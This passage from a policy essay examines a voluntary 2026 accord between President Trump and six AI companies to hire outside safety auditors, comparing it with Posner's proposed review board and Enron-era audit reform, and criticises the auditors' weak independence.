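The federal government has chosen voluntary promises on AI safety. President Trump and six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 and agreed on its first deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of December each must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *White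 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and for reviews by the companies' boards.

Posner's board would have examined a project before it began and could have forbidden it, whereas the auditors will monitor models for companies that hire them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The government's task force also looks different from the body of scientific reviewers that Posner's plan would require. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Their offices deal with foreign threats and unfair business practices, which are both relevant to AI, but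 neither office specializes in judging whether an experiment is safe.

The accord meets some of the objections to Posner's plan. It creates no large new agency, which should satisfy Huebert, and it does not let a panel of experts overrule elected politicians. It also improves on what CERN did in 2008, because someone outside the organization will examine the evidence. How much this helps depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. An auditor working under limits like those Anthropic placed on METR's report could reassure the company without giving the public much to check.

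The auditors' independence is also a problem under Johnson's fourth test, because a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, as it does for accountants who audit company accounts. After the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect accounting firms and punish bad work. Congress could pass a law that puts the accord's auditors under similar supervision and requires them to report serious dangers to the government. For now, a company can go on training a model even after its auditor warns that the model is too dangerous to train.
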